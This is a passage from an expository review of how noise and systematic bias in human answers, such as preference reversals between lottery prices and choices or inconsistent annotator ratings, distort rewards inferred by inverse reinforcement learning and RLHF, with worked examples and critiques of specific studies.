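In *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions* (Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues, 2010), 274 people answered every question six times over two sessions, enough to average out much of the noise. In some questions they gave a lottery's certainty equivalent in euros, and in others its probability equivalent, the chance of winning €120 that would be exactly as good as the lottery. A higher answer means a better lottery in both cases.

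| Lottery | Average certainty equivalent | Average probability equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% chance of €84 | €20.93 | 18.3% |
| 55% chance of €36 | €17.48 | 25.3% |
| 80% chance of €22 | €15.09 | 28.5% |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Each person's medians show the same conflict between the top and bottom lotteries. 143 people valued the riskier one strictly higher in money but gave the safer one the higher probability equivalent, and only 2 did the reverse. A learner that pooled these answers would infer that people are risk-seeking or risk-averse depending on which question it asked more often.

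When people chose directly between these two lotteries, they took the safer one 66% of the time, in line with the probability equivalents. For three other lotteries in the experiment, which guaranteed at least €8, valuations in money and in probabilities again gave opposite rankings, but people chose the riskiest over the safest 60% of the time, in line with the money valuations. In the data that O'Donoghue and colleagues analysed, the direction of the gap between choices and prices also varied with the type of lottery, so a correction worked out on one set of lotteries may be wrong for another.

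These data also count against describing each response mode with a single noise level, because the noise depended on the combination of lottery and mode. One person's repeated answers in euros varied most for the 25% chance of €84 (average standard deviation €4.43) and least for the 80% chance of €22 (€2.51). Probability equivalents varied least for the 25% chance of €84 (3.3 percentage points) and most for the 80% chance of €22 (7.3 percentage points).

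Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, estimated each person's attitude to risk separately for each response mode. Sixty people made 90 decisions each, and the researchers paid them for one decision picked at random. In the standard pricing task, people owned a lottery and named the lowest sum they would sell it for. In a mirror-image task, they owned a sum of cash and named the lowest chance of winning a prize that they would accept in exchange. They also made direct choices between P-bets paying $12 and $-bets paying $40.

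With selling prices, people made the classic reversal in 45% of comparisons and the opposite one in fewer than 4%. With probabilities instead of prices, reversals of either kind fell to 27%.

Collins and James then fitted a model for each person in each mode, with one parameter for attitude to risk and one for the amount of noise. The table shows how well people's rank on a parameter in one mode predicted their rank in another, where 1 means perfectly and 0 not at all.

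| Modes compared | Correlation of risk estimates | Correlation of noise estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selling prices and probabilities | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Selling prices and choices | −0.03 | 0.38 |
| Probabilities and choices | −0.06 | 0.35 |

None of the risk correlations differs reliably from zero, while all the noise correlations do. People who give erratic prices tend to make erratic choices too, but how cautious someone's prices look doesn't help predict how cautious their choices will look. The median person even appeared risk-averse in one valuation task and risk-seeking in the other. With 60 people, a weak positive correlation between risk estimates could have gone unnoticed, and errors in the estimates push any correlation towards zero, but the noise estimates came from the same answers and did correlate.

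Collins and James also fitted one attitude to risk and one noise level per person to all three kinds of answer at once, as a pooled learner does. Their noise model, by the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy, allows some reversals by chance. For selling prices, the fitted model predicted the classic reversal in 21% of comparisons and the opposite one in 20%. It accounted for most of the total number of reversals but almost none of the imbalance between the two kinds. It did much better for probabilities, predicting 23% and 10% where the experiment found 17% and 10%.

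Answers given in probabilities agree with choices more often than answers given in money, but people also made more outright mistakes with them. Each valuation task included two questions with an obvious right answer, such as the selling price of a "lottery" that pays $12 for certain. Not counting misses of a cent or a percentage point, 30% of people got both wrong when answering in probabilities, compared with 17% when answering in money. Collins and James suggest that two modes may agree because they lead people into similar errors, so a learner can't treat agreement between modes as proof that either is unbiased.

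Inattention can also distort inferred risk attitudes. *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions* (Belzil and Jagelka, 2025) estimates from a large experimental data set that failing to account properly for inattention errors on a complex but common type of task biases measured risk aversion by 50% for the median person.

### How noise in the head becomes bias in the answer

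So far noise and bias have been separate terms in a formula, but noise can cause bias. In Shubatt and Yang's model, people have stable preferences and every impression they form has zero-mean noise, yet their prices are wrong in a predictable direction.

The model starts from the difficulty of comparing options. A sure $5 is easy to compare with a sure $4. A 19% chance of $23.50 is hard to compare with $4, because the person has to weigh a bigger prize against worse odds. For any two options x and y, the person receives a mental signal

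signal = (+1 if x is better, −1 if y is better) + error

The error follows a bell curve centred on zero, and its spread grows as the comparison gets harder. In a direct choice, the person picks whichever option the signal favours and is right more than half the time.

Pricing a bet involves many comparisons. Experimenters often use a price list, in which people choose between the bet and each of a series of sure sums, and the point where they switch gives their price. People know how the sums rank but may be unsure where the bet belongs among them. If the signals carry no information, every position in the list seems equally likely for the bet, and the best guess is on average the middle. If the signals are somewhat informative, the guess lies between the middle and the true value.

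A list from $0 to $23.50 for the $-bet has its middle at $11.75, far above the $3.94 that the bet is worth to the person in the earlier example. An answer that moves 13% of the way to the middle is $1.00 too high, which is the whole bias in that example. The list for the P-bet ends at $4.75 and its middle is about $2.38, so any pull towards the middle is downwards. The pull is also weak, because a 94% chance of $4.75 is easy to compare with cash.

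With each repetition, the errors in the signals change but the pull towards the middle stays the same. The error in the person's answer is therefore a response bias, although the noise in their head is zero-mean. O'Donoghue and colleagues draw the same distinction. Their tests assume symmetric noise that leaves measurements unbiased, whereas in models like Shubatt and Yang's, people with stable preferences can give biased answers.

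The model also predicts that the direction of the bias depends on the units of the answer. Suppose people state the chance of winning $24 that would be as good as each bet. The $-bet is now easier to compare because its prize is $23.50. The P-bet is harder, and the relevant answers range from 0% to 94%, so its stated equivalents are pulled upwards. Pooling choices with probability equivalents should therefore exaggerate the P-bet's lead and make people look more cautious than they are.

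Shubatt and Yang tested this with 151 people, using three low-risk and three high-risk lotteries at two levels of stakes. Each person made 16 direct choices and valued all the lotteries, and was randomly assigned to state those values in either money or probabilities. Most choices favoured the low-risk lotteries. When people stated values in money, the high-risk lottery had the higher median value in all nine pairings, by $0.88 to $1.50, though the difference was not statistically significant in three of them. When they used probabilities, the low-risk lottery was valued more highly in all nine, by 27 to 32 percentage points.

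For the two bets in the worked example, a power curve that reproduces these gaps between medians has an α of about 1.2 for the money answers and about 0.4 for the probability answers. The same bets make the typical participant look fond of risk when answering in money and strongly averse to it when answering in probabilities. Shubatt and Yang estimated an intermediate α of 0.6 when they fitted their own model to more than a million direct choices between lotteries from earlier experiments.

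The median prices in Shubatt and Yang's experiment are also evidence against the noise model that Collins and James used. In that model, a few very high prices can raise the *average* price of the $-bet above that of the P-bet, but a person's median prices must agree with the choices they make most often. In the experiment, both the average and the median prices disagreed with those choices.

Another 152 people compared payments such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. They mostly chose the earlier payment, but in seven of nine pairings they gave the later one a higher median value in today's money. When people instead stated how long they would wait for $27.50, the earlier payment ranked higher in every pairing. A learner that pooled choices with money values would conclude that people are more patient than their choices imply.

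The change of direction fits Shubatt and Yang's model, but it also fits the older idea that people give too much weight to whatever unit they answer in. People's reports of how unsure they felt about their valuations help to separate the two explanations. They were 56% more unsure about the high-risk lotteries than the low-risk ones when valuing in money, but 16% less unsure when valuing in probabilities. People who felt more unsure than the median about their money valuations also reversed more often, by about 16 percentage points for both lotteries and delayed payments. This result is weaker evidence, with p-values of 0.065 and 0.042.

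A learner that used only choices would avoid the pull towards the middle, but a single β would still be wrong because noise varies with the difficulty of the comparison. In the lottery choices, people who saw the same pair twice changed their answer 16% of the time when the comparison was easiest and nearly 30% when it was hardest. Shubatt and Yang's model, which lets the noise vary with difficulty, explained 72% of the variation in choice rates between problems. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading account of how people distort amounts and probabilities, explained 59% with ordinary logistic noise. Such uneven noise can distort the rewards a Bradley-Terry model learns, as uneven attention did in Xing's example.

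## How large are the errors in experiments, and does fitting the noise level remove them?

Researchers can measure the error in an inferred reward only if they know the true reward, so they usually simulate people whose rewards they have chosen or tell volunteers what to aim for. In these experiments, the errors from leaving out a bias range from barely noticeable to so large that the learner would have done better without any data. Fitting the noise level reduces some of the errors, but it can't correct their direction.

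### Simulated people with known biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who plan ahead in biased ways. A rational planner values a situation by adding the immediate reward to the value of whatever is likely to follow, with later rewards counting slightly less. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time. In their simulations, myopic people give too little weight to the future, optimists overestimate the chance of good outcomes, and people with an "extremal" bias care about the best moment of an experience instead of its total reward.

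The experiments tested these biases in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible rewards. The learner watched a person take up to 30 actions and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. When it knew exactly how the person was biased, it inferred the reward well. At some strength, all but one of the biases even made the reward easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did.

A driving simulation with four possible rewards shows how this can happen. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged into traffic. Their behaviour gave about half of the information needed to identify the reward. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same way whatever their reward was, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it.

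The learner was much less accurate when it modelled biased people as merely noisy, with β fixed at 10. This loss was far larger than the difference in accuracy between any two biases. In some cases the learner's final beliefs were less accurate than its initial ones.

Chan and colleagues give the example of a person crossing a small icy grid that has one reward at the top and another at the bottom. The person looks at most four steps ahead, and only the bottom reward is that close, so they walk towards it even if the top one is much larger. A noisily rational person would take this route only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one. The learner therefore infers that this person values the two about equally or prefers the bottom one. Repeated observations of the same trip strengthen this mistaken inference.

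Learners with an approximate model of the bias often beat the learner that assumed only noise. This was true of learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and of one that modelled myopia as steep discounting when the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead. These learners had a large advantage, however, because the kind of bias was specified for them in advance. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether behaviour alone is enough to identify a person's bias in the first place.

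### How much damage can a small bias do?

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters whether a nearly correct one is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) compared the error in the inferred reward with the error in the learner's model of the person. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's actual action probabilities and the predicted ones.

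Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set and any positive divergence, however small, there could be a person whose behaviour stays within that divergence of the learner's model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one.

In their example, actions and the person's taste, θ, are both numbers between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 generally like low numbers, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. The true θ is close to 0, but people with this taste also overvalue a tiny range of actions next to 1, which makes each action in that range a billion times more likely than the learner's model predicts.

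If that range is a trillionth wide, the person chooses from it about 6 times in 10,000, and the divergence is only about 0.01. The learner's data happened to include one of those rare choices.

Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial and consider it unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with the recorded actions. The data set must also be unrepresentative. If the learner had thousands of this person's actions, it would detect that most were low numbers.

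Their second theorem is more encouraging. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The constant c describes how quickly predictions get worse as the reward moves away from its best-fitting value. Suppose the learner has unlimited data, and its model predicts the person's behaviour with a divergence of D when given the true reward. The best-fitting reward can improve on this by at most D, because a divergence cannot fall below zero. Strong log-concavity means that a reward at distance d from the best fit must predict worse by at least (c/2) × d². So if the true reward is at distance d, d² can be at most 2D/c.

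The condition rules out actions that become less attractive as a reward rises and then more attractive again. This is usually reasonable, since someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception, a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the condition as long as reward gaps stay within a fixed range. A wider range makes c smaller and the guarantee weaker.

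In Hong and colleagues' bound, the *squared* reward error is at most proportional to the divergence, although they describe the bound as linear. If a researcher improves the model enough to cut the divergence to a hundredth of its original value, the bound on the reward error itself falls only to a tenth.

A shift large enough to reverse a preference can therefore produce only a small divergence. Suppose A's true reward exceeds B's by 0.1, and a bias takes 0.3 off A. People then choose A 45% of the time, while the true rewards predict about 52%. The divergence is only 0.011, but the learner ranks B above A by 0.2. The divergence would also be 0.011 if the bias had added 0.3 to A, so a researcher can't tell from the divergence which way the reward has moved. A bias that always favours long answers can have the same average divergence as errors of the same size that favour long and short answers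 equally often.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make a more general version of this objection. They point out that two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together by squared distance, although they rank every course of action in opposite orders. They therefore measure how differently two rewards rank all courses of action, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the reverse. By this measure, they prove that no behavioural model whose predictions vary continuously with the reward, including the noisy-rational model, can guarantee a small error when behaviour departs even slightly from the model. The difficulty arises with people who are almost indifferent. Someone who chooses A over B 50.1% of the time behaves almost exactly like someone who does so 49.9% of the time, but they have opposite preferences.

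Mistakes of this kind do little harm if the learner only has to choose between A and B, since the person hardly cares which they get. They can do more harm when the learner extrapolates. In one case, a bias of $1.00 in the price of a lottery led to an error of almost $5 on another with a lower chance of winning.

Skalse and Abate show that inference is also sensitive to the discount factor, the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, then for some true rewards the inferred reward is almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose entering a room earns $990 and leaving it one step later costs $1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the exit charge counts as $990 at the time of entry, so the two payments cancel and the room does not affect plans. With a factor of 0.98, the charge counts as $980, and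 a visit seems to earn $10. Multiplying both payments by 100 raises this discrepancy to $1,000, and larger multiples raise it without limit.

Hong and colleagues also studied wrong discount factors and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They proved that the divergence is at most proportional to the difference between the two factors. This limit is very loose: for a grid with five possible actions, rewards of up to 4 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.9, it is 1,600. The errors in their simulations were much smaller than such limits allow. In three grid worlds, the learner inferred the value of reaching a goal from simulated people who discounted the future too steeply or underestimated how often they would slip. In the video game Lunar Lander, it inferred the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In all these cases, a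 small divergence went with a small error in the reward.

These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which describe the worst case over all possible rewards. In Hong and colleagues' simulations, the learner had to find only one unknown number, so the possible rewards did not include ones like the room with the entry payment. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of their negative results, provided the restricted set still includes the true reward.

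Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The people didn't allow properly for gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that mixed skilled play with the imitation in different proportions. The learner located the pad more accurately as the model got closer to the imitation. This supports efforts to improve models of people, but the last model in the series was an exact copy of the program that had produced the data, and a learner watching real people never has an exact model of them.

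More recent theory separates the error caused by a wrong model from the error caused by too little data. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers demonstrators who behave as if their reward were slightly different from their true one. When the learner uses the inferred reward in a new environment, more demonstrations reduce its loss, except for a part proportional to how much reward the demonstrators themselves lose because of the bias. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar split for learning from comparisons when the learner has inaccurate beliefs about a situation it can only partly observe.

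A misspecified learner can also move in the opposite direction to the bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with two groups of two responses each. The average log-odds favour the first group, largely because one of its responses beats one from the second group 98% of the time. But the best-fitting Bradley-Terry rewards are lower on average for the first group, because the fit depends on how many comparisons each response wins. A 98% win rate adds less than twice as many wins as a 50% win rate, but its log-odds are 3.9 rather than 0, which is enough to dominate the average log-odds.

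Some systematic errors do little harm. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports an experiment that trained reward models on preference labels from an ordered scale, after adding either systematic shifts or random errors. With shifted labels, average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels. Random errors did more damage, especially when they affected three quarters of the labels or more. This seems to contradict Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who note that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random error in their labels, unlike systematic error. However, *Beyond Binary Preferences* describes the shifts as calibration errors. If a shift does not depend on what the responses contain, it is a shared bias and should leave the ranking intact. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect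 of a bias towards a particular kind of response.

### Fitting β with known rewards

The rationality parameter β is the only part of the standard model that describes the person's mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to estimate it instead of guessing. Ghosal and colleagues do this in a separate calibration phase. They tell the person which reward to pursue, collect feedback, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable. If someone picks the better of two options 62% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, the log-odds are about 0.5, and so is the estimate of β. The learner then uses this value to infer an unknown reward.

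In simulated grid worlds, the noise parameter β was calibrated using four known rewards, with five pieces of feedback on each. The learner then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. When people's errors really were random, the fitted β worked about as well as the true one. It also worked much better than a default of 1 when people were very noisy.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone mistakenly chooses an option that is worse by 1. If the learner assumes a β of 1, this mistake has a probability of 27% under the true reward. With a β of 5, the probability is less than 1%, so a single mistake can make the learner nearly rule out the true reward.

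Ghosal and colleagues simulated three of the biases that Chan and colleagues had studied and measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward. Fitting β to demonstrations lowered regret for the myopic and extremal biases but made no difference for optimism. Even where it helped, the learner often did much worse than one that knew the exact bias.

Whether fitting β helps depends partly on whether the value fitted on known rewards also suits the unknown one. The best value was nearly the same across rewards for myopic people, but it varied for optimists, so a value fitted on one task could be wrong for the next. When people were extremely optimistic or pessimistic, no combination of reward and β described their behaviour well.

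A good fit did not guarantee the right reward either. When myopic people had a discount factor of 0.1, the noisy-rational model could match their behaviour almost perfectly, and the fitted β hardly varied. A learner using this model still did worse than one that modelled the myopia. These people cared so little about the future that almost every candidate reward explained their actions equally well.

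Ghosal and colleagues' analysis also suggests why fitting β can help with a bias. A lower β makes the learner give each answer less weight, so it stays closer to its initial beliefs. This helps when it has only five pieces of feedback and some are misleading, but the benefit fades as data accumulate. By then, if the learner can use rewards of any size, halving β only doubles all the fitted reward gaps.

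*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves a general version of this point. If people are noisily rational, the learner can assume any positive β and still correctly rank all ways of acting. The paper also proves that a wrong β is the only error in the noisy-rational model guaranteed to leave this ranking intact. Correcting β therefore can't restore a ranking that another error has changed, at least when all the data share one β.

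The requirements are looser for a learner that only needs to find the best way of acting. In every situation, people need only take the best action more often than any other. A bias too weak to change anyone's most frequent action does no harm for such a learner.

The scale of the rewards can still matter in practice. Villin and colleagues show that inferring a reward with the wrong scale leads to the wrong amount of randomness in behaviour. The limit on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in β, so it is 25 times as high for a 50% error as for a 10% error.

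Ghosal and colleagues also tested calibration on seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards the researchers had specified. The researchers fitted β on four of the rewards and inferred the fifth. Fitting β helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had deliberately made difficult by adding slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was largest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request.

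The study had only seven participants, so it supports few firm conclusions. Many of the errors in the demonstrations probably came from the slippery controls, and β is meant to describe random slips like these. Studying directional bias would require a task in which people tend to err in the same direction. Calibration tasks with known rewards could reveal such a tendency, but a fitted β could not, because it measures only how often people are wrong.

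When a learner chooses its own questions, β also affects which data it collects. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when people were noisy, and less informative when people were reliable. Changing β therefore changes the mix of response modes, and a different mix can change the inferred reward, as it did with choices and prices.

### A separate β for each comparison

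Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, abandon the single β and give every comparison its own. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the prompt, the two responses and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k determines how steeply β falls around it. In their larger experiment, t was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with a D of 0.2 then gets a β of 0.998, and one with a D of 0.6 gets 0.002. The formula allows for gradual adjustments, but with these settings it comes close to keeping or discarding each comparison.

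The experiments used two sets of multiple-choice questions that tempt people into well-known errors, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The BRU data set has 205 questions covering 8 biases. The CogBias data set has about 30,000 questions, and the researchers used 29 of its biases. They paired the correct answer to each question with an answer typical of the bias and, without using human raters, labelled the biased answer as preferred in three out of four comparisons. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to train a language model, and counted how often the language model chose the correct answer.

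The table shows the results for CogBias with Mistral-7B, a small language model that answered 42.4% of the questions correctly before this training.

| Biased comparisons per unbiased one | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β set by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased comparisons outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 gave results as bad as fixing it at 1, and so did choosing β at random for each comparison. On BRU, the model trained with the judge's β answered 49.2% of questions correctly, compared with 9–10% for the alternatives. However, the BRU test had only 21 questions, and the gain of 8 points over the untrained model was not statistically significant. A second small model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Training on CogBias did not noticeably change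 Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness.

The training objective explains why no fixed β worked. For each comparison, training minimises −log P, where P is the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. This always pushes the chosen response's reward up and the rejected response's reward down. When the two rewards are equal, the push has strength β/2, so lowering β weakens the push but cannot reverse it.

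Suppose raters compare the same two answers many times. The learner will rank the correct answer first only if

(number of unbiased comparisons × their β) > (number of biased comparisons × their β)

If biased and unbiased comparisons have the same β, it cancels out and the majority wins. When biased comparisons outnumber unbiased ones by three to one, the right answer wins only if the β for biased comparisons is less than a third of the β for unbiased ones. Halving only the β for biased comparisons, starting from equal values, would reduce the wrong answer's lead from 1.10 to about 0.58, but it would still be ahead.

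Another experiment on BRU fits this account. One version lowered β according to how likely each question was to cause a bias, whichever answer the rater chose. This reduced the weight of correct and biased choices equally, and the language model got 9.4% of the answers right, about the same as with a fixed β. When β depended on the chosen answer alone, it got 54.6% right.

The method therefore needs enough unbiased comparisons and a judge that can recognise them. Suppose a judge classifies 80% of each kind correctly and the learner discards everything the judge flags as biased. If there are 300 biased and 100 unbiased comparisons, 60 biased and 80 unbiased ones remain, so the correct answer wins. If there are 500 biased comparisons instead, 100 remain against the same 80 unbiased ones, and the wrong answer wins.

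The judge's accuracy made a large difference in the experiments too. On CogBias, it identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time overall. For the 21 kinds of bias on which it was right more than 85% of the time, using its β instead of a fixed one improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds on which it was right less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point.

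Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell to 57%, and calculated that the changes in β would still do more good than harm on average. But they did not train new models with these scores, and their calculation did not account for biased comparisons outnumbering the others.

The judge also consistently flagged the wrong response for certain kinds of bias. The researchers relied on 20 examples of each kind of bias, annotated by people who knew the right answers, to find these cases and reverse the judge's scores.

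If a bias affects every comparison, there are no unbiased ones to keep. In the earlier example, the raters who liked Z's format gave it the same bonus each time, even when they chose X. Suppose the judge detects this and lowers β for all comparisons between X and Z. Raters still choose Z 55% of the time, but the learner now treats these comparisons as very noisy, so it infers a larger difference in reward from the same small majority. It would put Z ahead by 0.4 instead of 0.2 with a β of 0.5, and by 2 with a β of 0.1, unless other comparisons or limits on training kept the estimate lower. To get the right answer, the learner would have to subtract the bonus of 1.2 from Z's reward.

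Lowering β only when raters choose Z would move the reward in the right direction, but the outcome would then depend on how heavily the judge penalises those choices. If it flags every choice of Z, X will win whatever the raters think. This is acceptable for questions with a provably correct answer, such as those in these experiments. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model is used to overrule what people say they want. For a matter of taste, such as how formal a reply should be, the judge could misclassify a real preference as a bias, and the learner would then discard the evidence for it.

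## Is human feedback on language models biased in a consistent direction?

Researchers can test for a consistent bias by asking someone for the same preference more than once, changing only the occasion, the wording or the response mode, and checking whether the answers move mostly one way. They can't measure the bias in a rating directly because nobody knows the true reward of a chatbot's answer. Several studies have found that feedback on language models is inconsistent, but few recorded which way the answers moved. The best evidence of a consistent direction concerns responses that agree with the user.

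### Asking the same person again

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the labels used to train language models do not reflect a stable preference. They propose four ways to check whether a person's answers are consistent. Most published data sets can't support these checks, because the same person rarely rates the same response twice.

| Check | Data it needs | What a failure suggests |
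| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal | The same item, rated by the same person in different sessions | The person has no real opinion |
| Framing | Items with the same meaning but different wording | The person forms an opinion on the spot from the wording |
| Order | The same two responses in both orders | The person answers carelessly |
| Cross-item | Several items about the same value, rated by the same person | The person has no coherent position, or an unsettled one |

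The score for the first three checks is the share of repeated questions on which a person gives the same answer, or one within about 15 points on a 100-point scale. It doesn't measure the direction of a change. Someone who adds 20 points whenever a prompt contains technical jargon fails as often as someone whose ratings drift 20 points up or down at random, though only the first has a response bias. None of the four checks compares ratings with choices. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a basic temporal check would add about $250 to a $5,000 labelling project.

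Ghafouri and colleagues tried the temporal check on PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbots' responses, and the framing check on PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are from 0 to 100. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the second data set, cautions that its annotators were all based in the United States and judged users' prompts instead of models' responses. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

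Many of these pairs are not contradictions. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs contain both the same prompt and the same response, and in the others one response may have been better. The PluriHarms figures come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers considered one prompt more harmful. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases are ones in which the person agreed with the researchers and rated that prompt more than 15 points higher.

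Some raters do contradict themselves. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, and judged that in 25 of them the person had no real opinion. Scores differed by an average of 35 points across the 44 cases, but the researchers did not analyse whether later scores tended to be higher or lower.

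The three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent do reveal a direction, because the paper gives the average rating for each wording.

| Topic of the prompts | Average harm rating, wording A | Average harm rating, wording B | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Looking for security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
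| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

Large discrepancies were about as common for the app as for the reactor. For the app, the increases and decreases almost cancelled out, as they would with noise. For the reactor, wording A raised the ratings by 14.9 points on average. This is the paper's most direct evidence of a response bias within people, but it rests on a single pair of prompts, and one researcher decided that the two wordings meant the same thing. Wording A mentions ignoring alarms and wording B mentions suppressing automatic shutdown, which some people might reasonably consider different. In a small follow-up survey, 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts, and the average shift was statistically significant for one pair.

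### Strict and lenient annotators

The paper's claim that inconsistency has a direction rests mainly on a comparison between annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings

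An annotator with a low ratio gave similar ratings to prompts on the same theme. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency skews ratings towards permissiveness and so is not symmetric noise.

The gap could arise even if no one's answers were biased. Suppose strict annotators think the typical prompt deserves a 70 and rate it consistently, while lenient annotators think it deserves a 57 and rate it with a lot of zero-mean noise. The more consistent half would then average 13 points higher than the less consistent half, even though every annotator's ratings average out to what they really think. To demonstrate that a person's ratings are biased, a study has to show that the same person's ratings move in a predictable direction when something irrelevant changes, as they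 may have done with the reactor prompts.

People who never contradict themselves can also look inconsistent by this ratio. Suppose two people rate five prompts about privacy and five harmless ones. The strict person gives every privacy prompt 100 and everything else 0. The lenient person gives 100 to the two worst privacy prompts and 0 to the rest. For privacy, the strict person's ratio is 0 and the lenient person's is about 1.7, even if both would give the same ratings again next week. Lenient people may therefore get higher ratios only because their cutoff falls in the middle of a theme.

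Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent annotators flips the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix's simulations, which drew five annotators at a time, the label changed for 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half rather than from everyone, and for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. The label therefore often depends on who rates the prompt, but this would also be true if strict and lenient annotators all reported their views perfectly. The 13 points are the gap in mean ratings between the two halves, although the paper's abstract describes them as the shift in mean ratings after filtering. Dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

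Ghafouri and colleagues anticipate the objection that a richer noise model, such as a Bradley-Terry model with extra parameters for each annotator and item, could handle these problems. They accept that such models are available but argue that developers should treat different failures differently, by discarding a rating from someone who has no opinion, rewriting a question whose wording sways people, and keeping a real disagreement about values. They argue that a single noise distribution can't separate these cases, and add that a standard noise model is least able to handle errors biased towards permissiveness.

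The argument about treatment is sound, but the one about permissiveness is weaker. A model with an offset for each annotator could account for a 13-point gap between strict and lenient people, but not for the shift in the reactor ratings, because that shift depends on the wording and the same people rated both versions. The model would also need a term for the wording, and someone would have to know that the wording shouldn't matter. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce better reward models.

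### Rating and comparing the same responses

The bias in lottery experiments became visible when people both chose between bets and priced them. The equivalent test for language models is to have people both rate and compare the same responses. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate the helpfulness of two responses on a five-point scale, then say which was better and by how much.

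Annotators' stated preferences mostly agreed with their ratings, with a correlation of 0.90 between the stated preference and the difference in ratings. When two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. In 7.4% of samples, the ratings differed but the annotators showed no overall preference. A five-point scale cannot record small differences, and averaging over several annotators can hide a preference, so neither result is a preference reversal.

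The design also favoured agreement. Annotators compared the responses just after rating them, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped the pairs with the most disagreement. They found a slight lean towards the response shown second, which won 41.6% of comparisons against 36.5% for the first, and was rated higher in 39.3% of cases against 33.9%. The lean is almost the same in ratings and comparisons, so it can't explain much disagreement between them, and it may only mean that stronger models wrote more of the second responses. Wang and colleagues did not sort the disagreements between ratings and comparisons by kind of response, such as long or confident ones, so their results leave open whether either method favours a particular kind.

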